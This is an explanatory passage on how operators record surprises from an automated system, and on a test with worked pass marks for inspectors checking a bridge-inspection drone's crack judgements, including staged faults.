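The last check continues after the test. Whenever the system surprises an operator, the operator writes down what happened, what they had expected and the circumstances. Harmless surprises and unexpected successes count too. The team divides the number of surprises by the hours or tasks worked. This rate should fall as operators gain experience, and may rise again after an update.

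People won't record everything. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues asked participants to watch for small deviations in a task the computer had taken over and to report them afterwards. They reported 50% of the deviations in the steering task, 40% in the monitoring task and 25% in the fuel task.

A falling rate of surprises can therefore mean that operators understand the system better or that they have stopped looking. Staged faults help distinguish the two. If a crew reports four of five staged faults, it is probably reporting about 80% of the real ones too, so if it logged 12 surprises, there were probably about 15. If it reports only one in five staged faults, there were probably about 60. This estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to notice as staged ones, which may be optimistic.

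### A pass mark for the bridge drone

The bridge drone judges 98% of dry images correctly and 93% of wet ones. An inspector who can predict it should know roughly these figures, check wet images more often, and notice when the dry figure no longer holds. Here is a test with invented pass marks:

| Part | What the inspector does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | Estimates how many of 100 images the drone will get wrong in each circumstance | 1 to 4 for dry concrete, 5 to 11 for wet, and "nobody knows" for steel |
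| Expected behaviour | Predicts whether the drone will report a crack in 20 images, ten of which it reports | At least 16 correct |
| Checking | Chooses which images to check, with 100 dry, 100 wet and time for 120 checks | At least 95 wet images, and at least 15 dry ones picked at random |
| Staged lens fault | Works through a simulated inspection in which the lens becomes scratched | Reports a problem within 40 checked dry images |

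The ranges in the first row come from tests of the drone, which were consistent with error rates of about one to four in 100 dry images and five to eleven in 100 wet ones. It would be unfair to expect inspectors to know these rates more precisely than the department does.

The checking mark follows from the error rates. The 200 images contain nine errors on average, two in dry images and seven in wet ones. An inspector who checks 60 of each will find an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.4 errors and miss 3.6. One who checks every wet image and 20 dry ones will find an average of 0.2 × 2 + 7 = 7.4 and miss 1.6, with the same number of checks.

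The inspector needs to check dry images as well as wet ones. Each dry check finds very little, but these checks are how an inspector would discover a scratched lens. For the same reason, the inspector must pick the dry images at random, not because they look suspicious.

For the staged fault, the drone first works normally for at least 20 minutes while the inspector also writes up reports. The testers then add the same faint streak to every image and raise the error rate on dry images from 2% to 7%. The limit of 40 checked images is two working days' worth at 20 a day. The automatic alert would take four or five days on average to detect this rise, and the department issues its reports after ten days. An inspector can detect the fault sooner by seeing that the streak is always in the same place, whereas the alert only counts errors.

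The testers should place exactly three errors among the 40 images, rather than leave the number to chance, so that every inspector gets the same evidence. At a 7% error rate, a random set of 40 images would contain about three errors on average, but one test in 18 would contain none, and the inspector in that test would have only the streak as evidence. The alert should be off in this part, because otherwise the testers can't tell what the inspector would have noticed alone. A separate run with the alert on can check that people respond to it properly.

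More training may help if one inspector fails, but if most of them fail the same part, the problem is more likely to be the display or the instructions. For example, if inspectors know the figures but still divide their checks equally, the software could put the wet images at the top of the list. The department should then repeat the test with inspectors who haven't taken it, comparing a group that has the new display with one that doesn't.

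The pass marks need to change when the drone does. If an update raises its reliability in rain to 98%, an inspector who passed the test for the old version but still spends nearly every check on images taken in rain will fail to predict the new version.
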